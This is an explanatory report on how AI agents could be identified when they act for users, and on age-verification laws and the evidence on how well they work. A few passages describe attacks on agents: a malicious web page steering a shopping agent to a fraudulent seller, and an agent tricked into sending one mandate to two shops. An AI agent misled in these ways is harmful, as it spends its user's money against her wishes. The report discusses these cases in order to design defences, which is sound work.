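**The records allow someone to trace the sale.** The shop signs a receipt for the order, and its payment processor signs one for the payment. If a regulator later asked who bought the bottle, the shop could produce the mandate, the receipt and its record of the age check. The payment records contain the same fingerprint of the cart and lead to the bank, which has the cardholder's name. AP2 does not specify how long each company should keep its records or how they would be used in a dispute.

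### What the phone's age signal adds

The age signal that California will require from operating-system providers would help little with this purchase. Its highest bracket is "18 and over", but the legal age for buying alcohol in the United States is 21, and the signal is based on an age that nobody has checked. Even if the shop accepted it, the company behind the agent probably couldn't pass it on, because the act restricts developers from sharing the signal with third parties.

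Whether the shop receives the buyer's age bracket also depends on where the agent runs. An agent on the buyer's phone might open the shop's app, which would then request the signal and receive the age bracket recorded for the phone. But the whisky agent was working while its owner slept, and an agent like that will often run on a computer in a data centre. No owner entered an age when that computer was set up, and if its operating system did record one, it wouldn't be the buyer's. If the agent uses the shop's website, the California act doesn't require any signal, because legislators dropped the proposed system for browsers.

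The age signal is more useful to the company that provides the agent. When a 14-year-old installs the agent's app, the company learns her age bracket and can apply it to her whole account. It could then stop her agent from ordering vapes or joining a dating site, even when the agent runs in the cloud.

An agent company could also tell shops that a particular agent works for an adult, so that each shop wouldn't have to run its own check. But the statement would be only as reliable as the check behind it. If that check was just a birth date typed into a phone, the company's signature would make an unverified claim look verified.

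### What the law requires

No law in force appears to require an AI agent to carry an identifier or disclose whom it acts for. The closest rules require disclosure that AI is involved. Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers could become part of the duty in Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which is meant to let people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Adler and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that bot disclosure laws cover the use of AI but not the identity of the person using it.

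For age-restricted goods, the legal duty stays with the seller. A shop that sells whisky to a child can't blame the agent, and Brannon warns sellers that their licence is still at risk. Texas requires some alcohol sellers to inspect and scan a buyer's ID, though its regulator won't start disciplining businesses under that rule until September 2027.

If an agent buys something its user didn't want, the outcome of the dispute will depend on what she authorised. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls this a threshold question. The answer can be unclear if the instruction was something like "order my regular groceries". South and colleagues explain that under the long-established law of agency, a person can be bound by her representative's actions if a reasonable outsider would have thought the representative had permission. Courts developed this rule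 for human representatives, and how they will apply it to software is uncertain. A signed mandate would give them a record of what the user authorised.

That gives banks and shops a good reason to demand mandates even if no law requires them. It also means the companies writing the standards will largely decide what identification agents need, at least for purchases.

### Lent credentials and agents that exceed their limits

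A thief who copied the whisky buyer's mandate would have permission to buy one bottle, and couldn't use it without the agent's key. An identifier that lasts for months and works on many sites would be more useful to a thief. Chan and colleagues warn that identifiers could be stolen, and that leaked records of what an agent does could show attackers which users are worth targeting.

Lending a credential is harder to prevent than theft because the owner cooperates. An older brother could prove his own age, sign the mandate and let a 16-year-old choose the whisky, and every signature would be valid. He could already buy the bottle for him in a shop, but the mandate at least leaves evidence of who approved the purchase.

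Credential lending could become more serious at scale. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if sites let people use a credential without limit. People would pass the check for a small fee and hand their accounts over to software, much as some already solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, for a fraction of a cent. If each credential were limited to one account per site, a fraudster would have to recruit a new person for every account, as they do under OpenAI's similar limit on verification. Fraud would still be possible, but automating it would lose most of its advantage.

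Mandates protect users well against an agent that tries to spend too much, because software at the bank or shop rejects the order. An agent can still make a bad purchase within the limits. For example, a malicious web page could steer it to a dishonest seller who charges $49 for whisky and never delivers it. Tighter limits would help, but the user would have to write them and read them before signing. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests approve them without looking.

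AP2 also has a weakness in how it prevents a mandate from being used twice. Its documentation treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, yet instructs that agent not to reuse a mandate until a shop or bank has rejected the first attempt. If somebody tricked the agent into sending the whisky mandate to two shops at once, each could see valid permission for one bottle. A bank that tracks mandates might catch the duplicate. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues, who add a check to AP2 that allows each mandate to be used only once. The design in *Provable Authority* reserves the money against the user's limit before issuing a single-purchase credential.

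AP2 doesn't yet cover agents that hire other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of research, describes credentials that an agent can pass on only with the same permissions or fewer. Cancelling permission is harder when several users share one agent. In one design in the survey, the agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of permission remains valid, so one user's cancellation doesn't cut off the others.

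### Agents without a known owner

Honest people will be the first to identify their agents. A criminal can run an open-weight model on his own computer and have it use an ordinary browser without signing anything. Adler and colleagues expect that such agents will be able to imitate human behaviour convincingly. A site that wants to exclude all unidentified agents may then have to ask its human visitors for identification too.

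One alternative is to trace agents only after something goes wrong. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting a distinctive piece of text, called a "canary", in material that a troublesome agent will read. The company that provides the agent can then search its records for the text and find the account responsible. Nobody has to register in advance or reveal their identity on every visit. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when the agent's owner wasn't trying to hide. More elaborate ones survived paraphrasing, and filtering them out made the agent worse at its task.

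This would suit cases where an agent has gone wrong without its owner noticing, which may turn out to be common. It wouldn't catch the criminal with the open-weight model, because no company holds records of what his agent read. Identification wouldn't stop him directly either, though a shop could refuse to deal with an agent that offers no identification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents is less mature, so shops and users may have to wait for some of the most useful tools.

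Refusing unidentified agents also burdens honest people. Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that about 850 million people have no official identification. They also expect a voluntary scheme to become less voluntary over time. Once most people with nothing to hide vouch for their agents, sites will start to suspect those who don't. A person who runs her own agent at home may have trouble even if she is willing to identify herself, because AP2 lets shops rely on a list of trusted agent companies instead of a credential from the user. Large companies will probably get onto such lists more easily than volunteer projects.

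Identification can also let agents use sites that would otherwise block them. South and colleagues give the example of Australia's social media ban for children. A platform that makes every user prove their age with an ID or a face scan may accidentally block agents, including those that help people who can't easily use the site themselves. With a delegation credential, the platform could admit an agent acting for a user it has already checked.

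Chan and colleagues don't think identity binding is appropriate for every use of agents. They suggest that sites could offer agents a separate channel with faster service and higher limits, which would give owners a reason to use it while keeping ordinary access open. When an agent makes a purchase, the bank already knows who is paying, so asking the agent to prove its authority intrudes little further on the buyer's privacy. A whistleblower whose agent posts documents on a forum has good reason to stay anonymous, and the forum's operator could deal with most abuse by limiting how often unidentified agents may post.

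## The case against mandatory checks, and how US courts have ruled

Opponents of mandatory checks think everybody, not only whistleblowers, should be able to read, download and ask questions without giving their age or name. EFF (2026) takes the broadest view, that nobody should have to state their age to use the internet, let alone prove it. Eric Goldman, a law professor, also opposes every online mandate of this kind in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*, his commentary on the Texas litigation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Apple, Google, Amazon and Meta, has concentrated on the app-store laws that require age verification.

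### Lawful speech behind a check

To identify children, an app store has to check adults too. A 50-year-old Texan who opens an account to download a newspaper app must show that she is an adult, although even a 12-year-old could lawfully read the newspaper. CCIA made this its main argument when it sued Alabama over its app-store law in October 2026. According to Jones (2026), in *CCIA Files Lawsuit Arguing Alabama’s App Store Law Likely Violates First Amendment*, CCIA argues in its complaint that the law "walls off virtually all mobile apps", including political, educational and religious ones. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said people shouldn't need ID to get information online any more than to enter a bookstore. He also said that all internet users would have to show government ID, which probably overstates the law, because Alabama's attorney general decides which methods are acceptable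 and could allow facial age estimation.

EFF's main worry is anonymity, because verification ties a person's offline identity to what they do online. People lose more anonymity when a chatbot company does the checking than when an app store does, since many adults have already given Apple or Google a name and a payment card. A man who wonders whether he is an alcoholic, or whether his employer is breaking the law, may ask a chatbot only because the company doesn't know who he is. EFF's objection applies much more to a passport scan than to the typed birth date that California accepts, and a proof of age that reveals nothing else would partly answer it.

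Teenagers also have First Amendment rights. Students Engaged in Advancing Texas (SEAT), a group whose members range from middle school to college age, sued over the Texas act in October 2025 together with two minors. Their lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) objected that teenagers could not download any app without a parent's consent. SEAT later told the Supreme Court that minors lose access to news and educational content every day the law is in force, according to MediaPost's *Groups Seek Emergency Block On Texas Law Restricting App Downloads* (2026).

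Under the act, a minor loses access only when a parent refuses or doesn't answer. But the act also restricts parents who would rather not be asked. A mother who trusts her 17-year-old to choose his own apps can't approve them all in advance, because the act forbids blanket consent.

### Teenagers who have nobody to ask

Some people who are entitled to pass a check will fail it. CCIA argued in its suit against Utah's app-store law that the law excludes minors without verifiable guardians, according to MLex's *CCIA sues to block Utah app store law* (2026). A 16-year-old might live with a grandmother who never went to court to become his guardian. She could prove her age to a Texas app store but not her legal authority over him, so he might be unable to download a bus-ticket app. Adults without current ID could also have trouble, though how many would depend on the methods a store offers.

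Other teenagers need help because of a parent. The Texas act's exception for emergency services doesn't cover BetterHelp, an app that connects people with therapists, so a boy whose father hits him would need a parent's permission to download it. He might first ask a chatbot whether what happens at home is normal.

Supporters of parental consent can point to the families in the chatbot lawsuits, some of whom learned only after a death what their child had been confiding. Telling parents more would have helped those children but could endanger this boy, and the act provides no way to distinguish the two situations. California's age-signal act largely avoids the problem because it requires neither documents nor a parent's approval for downloads.

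### Who bears the cost

The Texas act's rating and reporting duties apply to every developer with an app in the stores. Google told the court that developers might delay improvements, including safety fixes, because each update could force millions of minors to get their parents' consent again.

A large company can spread this work over many users, but a hobbyist whose free app has 300 users may find it easier to withdraw the app from Texas. App stores also have reason to be strict with small developers, since they face penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

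Open-source programmers had a similar complaint in California. In a May letter to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, EFF (2026) said the proposed amendments to the age-signal act would impose "especially severe burdens" on them. The open-source exemption that followed helps people who distribute operating systems, but not a volunteer whose app is in a covered store.

### Whether the checks spread

EFF accepts that California's act requires only a declared age, but it expects the system to grow stricter. It argues that the fines will push operating-system providers to verify ages to protect themselves. Many opponents also expect legislators to attach new restrictions to the age signal once every phone sends one.

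Because of the act's good-faith protection, providers have less reason to verify ages than EFF suggests. Other states' laws put more pressure on them to verify, because several don't allow a typed birth date as proof of age. A chatbot company with customers across the country would therefore find a verified age signal more useful than a declared one. Apple and Google could reasonably decide to run one strict system everywhere, which would fulfill EFF's prediction, though because of other states' laws rather than this act.

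Legislators quickly attached new restrictions to the age signal. Adam's Law, which relies on the signal to decide who gets the restricted chatbot, became law before the age-signal act took effect. This did not surprise the sponsors, since Wicks worked on both. Illinois legislators put an age signal and default protections on social media into a single bill.

The Senate dropped the browser proposal after EFF and others objected, so organised opposition can stop a law from being extended. But people who use chatbots in a browser may not be better off, because Adam's Law could subject them to a face scan where a browser signal might have been enough. EFF would reply that California shouldn't require either.

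So far, lawmakers have attached new duties to the signal about as fast as opponents feared, mostly where its sponsors had planned them. California has not replaced declared ages with verified ones.

### *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

The First Amendment restrains governments, so it doesn't stop OpenAI or Anthropic from choosing to ask for ID. When a law requires the check, a court first decides how demanding a test to apply, which often determines the outcome. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that its law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Under rational-basis review, the law only has to be a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate aim.

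Texas passed a law in 2023 that requires websites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. A federal judge blocked it. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, then lifted the block on the age checks in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2024), finding that they were rationally related to keeping minors away from pornography.

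The Supreme Court upheld the law in June 2025 but applied intermediate scrutiny. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, and that a state that may keep such material from children may also require proof of age. It held that the burden on adults is incidental.

Lower courts still disagree about how far that reasoning goes. Josh Blackman, a professor at South Texas College of Law, told The Washington Times (2025) that the decision was "grounded pretty closely to protecting children from pornographic material" and did little to settle questions about broader laws. Others expected courts to apply it more widely. Masnick and Gellis report in *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, that a federal appeals court ruled for Ohio in June 2026 in a case about a law restricting minors' use of social media.

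### The bookstore at the door

CCIA and the students filed separate suits against the Texas app-store act on 16 October 2025. Judge Robert Pitman, of the federal district court in Austin, blocked it on 23 December, nine days before it was due to take effect. His *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (Pitman, 2025) compares the act to a law requiring every bookstore to check each customer's age at the door, and to get a parent's consent before a child could enter and again before the child could buy a book.

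The comparison is a little unfair to Texas, because an adult who already has an account may never have to prove anything, but it is fairly accurate for children.

Pitman applied strict scrutiny for two separate reasons. Because of the exception for admissions tests, a child could download the College Board's app freely but would need consent for a newspaper's, which he considered a distinction based on content. Texas had also acknowledged at the hearing that it wanted to shield minors from speech it thought harmful.

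The state then had to justify covering almost every app. It called apps a possible health hazard, but Pitman found no evidence that teenagers are harmed by using a dictionary or a weather app. The act also restricted apps meant to improve health, such as Calm and Strava, while leaving much of the same material available through the phone's preinstalled browser. He thought Texas could have encouraged voluntary filters, taught parents to use them, or regulated only apps it could show to be addictive. He concluded that the act would fail even under intermediate scrutiny, because Texas had offered no evidence connecting its methods to its goals.

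Pitman also thought parts of the act were too vague to enforce. Developers must report anything that "materially changes" an app, and he thought Texas could plausibly apply this requirement to Spotify adding podcasts, or even to each new song on Apple Music.

He acknowledged "suicides following chatbot interactions", citing a brief from outside scholars, but noted that Texas had not relied on such harms to justify the act. A state that defended a narrower chatbot law with evidence about chatbots would avoid much of his criticism.

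### The Fifth Circuit's answer

The Fifth Circuit suspended Pitman's injunction on 28 May 2026 and explained a week later, in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), that he had probably applied the wrong test. The judges reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because the user gives personal data in exchange. A child who downloads an app also accepts its terms of service, which may waive the right to sue. Courts protect commercial speech less strongly than other speech, so Texas needed only a "reasonable fit" between its aims and its methods. The judges thought age checks, consent and ratings probably met that standard by helping parents supervise their children. In a footnote they suggested that the act might not regulate speech at all.

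The judges also disagreed with Pitman on most other points. They thought the exemption for emergency apps depended on why people need the apps, not on the apps' content, and that a court could strike out the testing exemption and keep the rest of the law. They defined a "material" change as one that could influence whether a parent lets a child keep using the app. They added that even if the plaintiffs were right, Pitman should have blocked the law only for them and for identified members of CCIA, not for everybody.

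Goldman objects that the order treats every app download as a sale. A religious group that gives away an app is no more making a commercial offer than one that hands out leaflets, and many free apps collect no private data. He also points out that Texas regulates access to the store itself, before the user sees any listings. That last objection seems the hardest to answer. The court's reasoning gives Texas a good argument for regulating a contract between a 13-year-old and a games company, but a much weaker one for making a 50-year-old prove her age to get a free app from her church.

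Goldman also criticises the Fifth Circuit judges for ignoring the link between the Supreme Court's 2025 decision and material that is obscene for minors. They had less need to discuss it because they applied intermediate scrutiny based on the kind of transaction, rather than the kind of material as the Supreme Court had. If other courts adopt the Fifth Circuit's approach, states could require age checks for nearly any app, since nearly every app has a listing and terms of service. Only two of the three judges endorsed the reasoning, as Catharina Haynes agreed only with the sentence that suspended the injunction.

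### What the interim orders decide

The students asked the Supreme Court to restore the injunction, arguing in their emergency application (SEAT, 2026) that the act would fail any level of scrutiny. The Court refused on 6 July in two one-sentence orders, according to *Supreme Court won't block Texas app-store age check* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Neither the Fifth Circuit nor the Supreme Court has ruled that the act is constitutional. A preliminary injunction blocks a law while a court hears the case, and a stay suspends the injunction during an appeal. To grant either, judges predict who will probably win and weigh the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, which is why the word "likely" appears throughout the Fifth Circuit's order. The Supreme Court's one-sentence refusal shows even less about the justices' views of the act. The Fifth Circuit still has to decide the appeal, and unless the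 parties settle or drop the case, Pitman would then have to hear it in full. By early December 2026, no court appears to have issued a final ruling.

An interim order can still have lasting effects. Goldman notes that Apple and Google began complying before seeing the Fifth Circuit's reasons. He sees no chance that they would remove their systems if Texas eventually lost. That is too confident, though Brazil's law alone would give both companies a reason to keep much of what they have built.

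### Suits over other laws

On 24 July a different Fifth Circuit panel ruled on HB 18, an earlier Texas law aimed mainly at social media, in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (Douglas, 2026). The panel held that the Supreme Court's 2025 decision ended the challenge to age checks on sites where more than a third of the material is sexual. But it left Texas unable to enforce a duty to filter harmful content, because that duty conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what others post. The panel did not decide the remaining constitutional questions.

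In that case, the students and other users could not challenge most of the disputed provisions, because the law regulated platforms and the plaintiffs hadn't shown that platforms were likely to censor them in response. Users may therefore struggle to challenge an age-signal law that regulates only companies, and the companies may prefer to comply. The problem is probably smaller for the app-store acts, which directly require stores to refuse a minor whose parent hasn't consented.

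HB 18 also required people to register their age before creating a social-media account. Pitman blocked several parts of the law but let that requirement stand, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that it prohibited speech on its own. His decision suggests that California's use of declared ages would be easier to defend in court than Texas's requirement to verify them.

Nobody appears to have sued over California's age-signal act. EFF calls it unconstitutional, but Google and Meta endorsed it. In November 2026, the two companies and TikTok did sue to stop another California law, which bans addictive social-media features for children (Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*).

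In Utah, CCIA (2026) sued in February, arguing that the act imposed age checks and parental consent, and compelled speech by making developers rate their own apps. It dropped the suit in April, after the state gave up its power to enforce the act. Parents of harmed minors may still sue app stores, according to Deseret News (2026). This makes the act difficult to challenge in advance because a court has no state enforcer to restrain. An app store may have to wait for a parent to sue and then raise the First Amendment in its defence.

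Alabama is the most likely place for a new ruling. The Fifth Circuit's order doesn't bind courts there because Alabama is in the Eleventh Circuit. If the two appeals courts disagreed, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take up the question.

| Law | Latest step in court | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas age checks on pornographic sites | Supreme Court upheld them in June 2025 | In force |
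| Texas App Store Accountability Act | Supreme Court refused in July 2026 to restore the injunction | In force, with no final ruling |
| Texas HB 18, on social media | Fifth Circuit ruled in July 2026 on parts of it | Filtering duty still blocked |
| Utah app-store act | CCIA dropped its suit in April 2026 | Most of it starts 6 May 2027 |
| Alabama app-store act | CCIA sued in October 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 |
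| California age-signal act | No known suit | Starts 1 January 2027 |

### Would the reasoning cover a general-purpose chatbot?

A general-purpose chatbot doesn't fit neatly into any of these cases. Most of what it writes, such as homework help, recipes or an explanation of a lease, is lawful for readers of any age, but it can also produce sexual role-play or encourage a teenager to self-harm.

A state defending a chatbot law could argue that the Fifth Circuit's view of transactions applies to chatbot apps, which have listings and terms of service and collect more intimate data than most apps do. It could add that a law limited to chatbots is much narrower than one covering dictionaries and weather apps, and it could offer evidence of specific harms. Where a chatbot produces sexual material on request, the Supreme Court's 2025 reasoning would apply fairly directly. The state might also argue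 that limits on memory, notifications and hours of use regulate product design, not speech. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, the judge in the Setzer family's suit against Character.AI declined to hold, at that early stage, that it did.

Opponents of mandatory checks argue that minors have a right to read most of what a chatbot writes. The Supreme Court has accepted age checks for material that a state may keep from children, but the Texas law it upheld in 2025 applied only to sites where more than a third of the material is sexual, and a general-purpose chatbot would presumably fall far below that. Pitman quoted the Court's 2011 decision on violent video games, which held that states have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". Users' questions are also speech, and some people won't ask them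 if they must first show a passport.

The Fifth Circuit's transaction argument is also limited to downloading and buying apps, while the chatbot laws regulate what happens afterwards, including what the chatbot may say. New York will bar operators from giving anyone who hasn't proved they are an adult access to a chatbot that states personal opinions. That looks much more like content regulation than a rule about app listings does, and it applies to adults who decline to prove their age.

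Courts will therefore probably uphold some of the chatbot laws and strike down others. California's rules for apps are the easiest to defend, because an adult keeps full access to the chatbot by typing a birth date. New York's opinion rule is harder to defend. The GUARD Act, if Congress ever passed it, would face the strongest version of the opponents' argument, because it combines checks on every user with a ban on minors, though the Fifth Circuit might uphold even that. A challenge to New York's act would go to federal courts that aren't bound by the Fifth Circuit, and they would have no Supreme Court decision on chatbots to follow.

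## How well age and identity checks have worked in online regulation

Judge Pitman blocked the Texas app-store act partly because the state had offered no evidence connecting its methods to its goals. Evidence about age checks now exists, much of it from other countries. Australia has barred under-16s from holding social-media accounts since 10 December 2025, and Britain has required strict checks on pornography sites since July 2025. Regulators in both countries have measured what children did before and after the rules took effect. Researchers have also studied the American laws on pornography sites, and South Korea and China were checking the identities of internet users and gamers much earlier.

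Each of these rules applied to a whole country or state at once, so nobody could exempt a random group of children for comparison. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the rule, and some studies include no such estimate.

### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

The Australian law requires social-media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from holding accounts. It doesn't stop them from watching whatever a platform shows to people who haven't logged in. A platform that fails to take these steps can face a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million, but the law doesn't penalise children or parents.

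According to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance report from Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and had stopped more than 300,000 others from signing in by March 2026. The platforms supplied these figures, which count accounts rather than children. One child may have had accounts on several platforms, including some she had forgotten about.

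Surveys of families show a smaller change. In January and February 2026, eSafety asked 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 about accounts before and after the law took effect. The share who said their child had an account fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. The parents relied on memory and on what their children had told them.

For a later survey, *Early days, early insights* (2026), which Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design, eSafety questioned the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before or around the start of the ban, and again in March and April. The share with an account on at least one of ten covered platforms, which include Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used one of those platforms in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

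Out of every 100 children in that survey, 52 had an account at the start. Three months later, 37 of them still had one, 13 did not, and a couple gave no clear answer. Five other children had got an account in the meantime. Of the 13 who no longer had one, ten still used the platforms without an account of their own and three had stopped.

That may understate the law's effect a little, since it only restricts accounts, and a child who can't log in normally can't post or receive private messages. But about two-thirds of children told eSafety that the restrictions had not affected them, and children reported using social media as often as before.

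In the survey, children who still had an account could give more than one reason for having it. Half (50.2%) said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37.1% said the account already listed them as 16 or over. Smaller shares said a check had got their age wrong (18.2%), a parent had helped them (10.9%), or they had used a VPN (7.4%).

Most Australian children hadn't needed a VPN to keep an account, because nobody had checked their age. The 7.4% therefore doesn't show that few would ever use one, and evasion could rise if platforms start checking properly.

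The survey also found some movement to other services. The share of children using messaging apps at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. Use of Pinterest, which the regulator had not listed as covered, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and use of Reddit, which is covered, rose from 6.1% to 9.4%. Use of AI chatbots did not change significantly. Among children who had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share whose parents didn't know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. This may help explain why the parent survey found a larger fall in accounts than the child survey did.

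eSafety had no comparison group, so it can't separate the law's effect from other changes between November and April. The children were several months older by the second survey, and older children tend to use social media more, so the survey may understate the effect. It may also overstate it, because some children may have been reluctant to admit to having accounts that platforms were legally required to close. An independent survey found a similar level of use. The Daily Aus' *Govt doubles down on fines for social media ban breaches* reports that 85% of 408 Australian adolescents were still accessing social media after three months, according to researchers writing in the British Medical Journal.

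### Why good tools produced weak results

Before the ban began, the government paid for a national trial of age-assurance tools. According to eSafety, the trial found facial age estimation to be popular and effective, especially for confirming that somebody is well above or well below an age threshold. Even if a trial shows that a tool works, it can't show whether a platform with millions of teenage users will use it well.

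At least one platform wrote to children who had truthfully given an age under 16 and invited them to take an age check if that age was wrong. Some of the 14- and 15-year-olds who accepted would have passed, because facial age estimates are least reliable near the age threshold. Some platforms let users repeat a check more than ten times, though the firms that make the checks generally recommend no more than five attempts. Others relied on software that infers age from behaviour, which in some cases took months to flag a child with confidence. In one of the regulator's examples, a mother reports her own 14-year-old's account and learns that she needs a lawyer's letter to prove she is the parent.

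Some platforms had also declined to use the age signals available from devices, or were still deciding, although a few of them had spent years arguing that app stores should do more of the checking. Others opted in to Apple's age-range feature. California's age-signal act at least removes the choice of whether to use such signals.

In March the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement in at least some cases by mid-year. On 19 August the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said enforcement action was likely, but MLex reported that the regulator had not yet started a civil-penalty case. The government has proposed doubling the maximum penalty for systematic breaches to A$99 million, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Legal challenges to the ban were due to be heard in November, according to EconoTimes.

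### How accurate a guess from a face can be

Much of what went wrong in Australia was caused by the error in facial age estimation. The AVPA's figure of about a year and a half comes from the industry, but NIST has tested the software independently. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) report in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* that the average error on a common set of visa photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. Estimates are usually closer for teenagers than for older adults, which may explain part of the gap between the two figures, and the software has probably improved since 2024.

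Suppose that a system's age estimates follow a bell curve centered on a person's true age, with a standard deviation of two years. Its average error is then about 1.6 years, close to what the industry reports. If a website that excludes anyone under 18 sets the pass mark at 18, a 17-year-old gets in whenever the system overestimates her age by a year or more. One year is half a standard deviation, so this happens about 31% of the time.

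The website can raise the pass mark. The table gives the result for 1,000 people of each age, each checked once.

| True age | Pass mark 18 | Pass mark 21 | Pass mark 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 159 wrongly admitted | 6 wrongly admitted | Fewer than 1 wrongly admitted |
| 17 | 309 wrongly admitted | 23 wrongly admitted | 1 wrongly admitted |
| 20 | 159 wrongly stopped | 691 wrongly stopped | 933 wrongly stopped |
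| 24 | 1 wrongly stopped | 67 wrongly stopped | 309 wrongly stopped |

Raising the estimated age needed to pass from 18 to 21 cuts the number of minors admitted from 468 to 29, but raises the number of adults stopped from 160 to 758. At 23, hardly any minors get through, but nearly all the 20-year-olds and almost a third of the 24-year-olds fail. Britain's regulator calls a raised threshold a "challenge age", after the shops that ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID. It expects sites to offer people who fail a second check, such as photo ID. The adults who still can't get in are the young ones who have no documents or don't want to show them to a pornography site.

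A less accurate system performs worse at every age threshold. If the standard deviation were four years, which gives an average error close to NIST's 3.1 years, about 67 of the 1,000 17-year-olds, rather than one, would pass a threshold of 23.

A threshold of 16 is harder to enforce because there is less room to raise the pass mark. With the two-year system and a pass mark of 16, 309 of 1,000 15-year-olds pass and 309 of 1,000 17-year-olds fail. Raising the mark to 18 lets in only 67 of the 15-year-olds but blocks 691 of the 17-year-olds, who are entitled to accounts and often have no government ID to use instead. A platform may therefore prefer a lenient setting even if it takes the law seriously.

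Allowing repeated attempts makes a lenient setting even more lenient. If each try were independent, a 15-year-old with a 31% chance of passing once would have an 84% chance of passing at least once in five tries, and about 98% in ten. The true figures are lower because attempts aren't independent, since someone who looks young on one try will usually look young on the next. Even so, the number of attempts allowed matters nearly as much as the software.

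### Britain's checks on pornography sites

Britain's Online Safety Act requires pornography sites to use age checks that are "highly effective" at identifying children. Its communications regulator lists seven methods that can meet this standard, including facial age estimation, photo ID and checks with a mobile network. Self-declaration of age does not meet it. Facial age estimation accounted for 68% of completed checks on the pornography sites the regulator examined.

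Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), the regulator's assessment of roughly the first six months, counted over 69 million completed checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, about 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The sample wasn't representative, and it included dating and social-media services as well as pornography sites. The total doesn't show how many children the checks stopped.

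Compliance was strong among large sites but poor among small ones. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had age checks, up from 41 in August 2025. Another ten blocked British visitors, and the remaining 26 still showed pornography to anyone. All of the top ten had checks. However, Ofcom said the number in the top 100 with checks had been falling since January 2026, because increasingly popular sites without checks were displacing them. There are perhaps 20,000 adult sites in all, and the top 100 get only about a fifth of British visits to them.

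Estimated daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after the checks began. The estimate comes from a commercial tracking firm and counts a person more than once if they visit several sites or use several devices. It also misses people who connected to a VPN before opening a site, so some of the drop may reflect people who still visited but appeared to be abroad.

Most of the lost visitors were probably adults, since adults make up most of the audience, though Ofcom couldn't separate adults from children in the data. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, 47% of the adults said they had watched less pornography since the checks began. Some may have welcomed a reason to cut down, while others presumably didn't trust a pornography site or its contractor with images of their faces.

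Some visitors went to sites that don't check ages. Of 17 such sites that Ofcom followed from April 2025 to January 2026, ten gained traffic, and one grew from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to around 25,000. But total traffic to the sites without checks stayed roughly steady, so most of the people who left don't seem to have gone to them.

### What British children did

Ofcom put tracking software on the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. *Children’s Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) reports that 8% of the children opened a pornography site in a four-week period. Half of those children opened only sites with age checks. The other half, 4% of the sample, reached at least one site with no check and therefore most likely saw pornography.

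About 65% of the children's visits lasted less than ten seconds, which suggests that many children met a check and either gave up or tried another site. Five of the children had also been tracked before the biggest sites introduced checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more pornography sites than before. One 14-year-old boy went from using only Pornhub to trying 25 sites, and he spent nearly half of his hour on one that had no check.

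Five children are too few to prove anything, but the pattern fits the rest of the data. The checks worked on the sites that had them, but a determined child could find a site without them. Of the children who visited pornography sites, 62% reached one directly from a search engine at least once. When the regulator searched Google for general pornographic terms in May 2026, a third of the first-page results led to sites with no protection.

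Most of the tracking study's limits would make it understate children's use of pornography sites. Children knew that researchers were tracking them. On an iPhone, turning on a personal VPN switched off the tracker, so the study would have missed some of the children who were trying hardest. Ofcom also left one child out of the averages because that child accounted for more than half of all the time spent on these sites. The study stopped at age 14, just before the years when interest in pornography is likely to be highest.

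Age checks worked less well on dating apps, which used them to keep out everyone under 18. The share of online 15- to 17-year-olds who visited one of the three most popular dating apps was about 12% both in May 2025, before the duties took effect, and in December. The samples were small, at 193 and 118 teenagers. An obvious reason for the failure is that several of the dating services Ofcom examined were using facial estimation without a raised pass mark, and in the worked example such a system admits nearly a third of 17-year-olds. The services have since begun to raise their pass marks.

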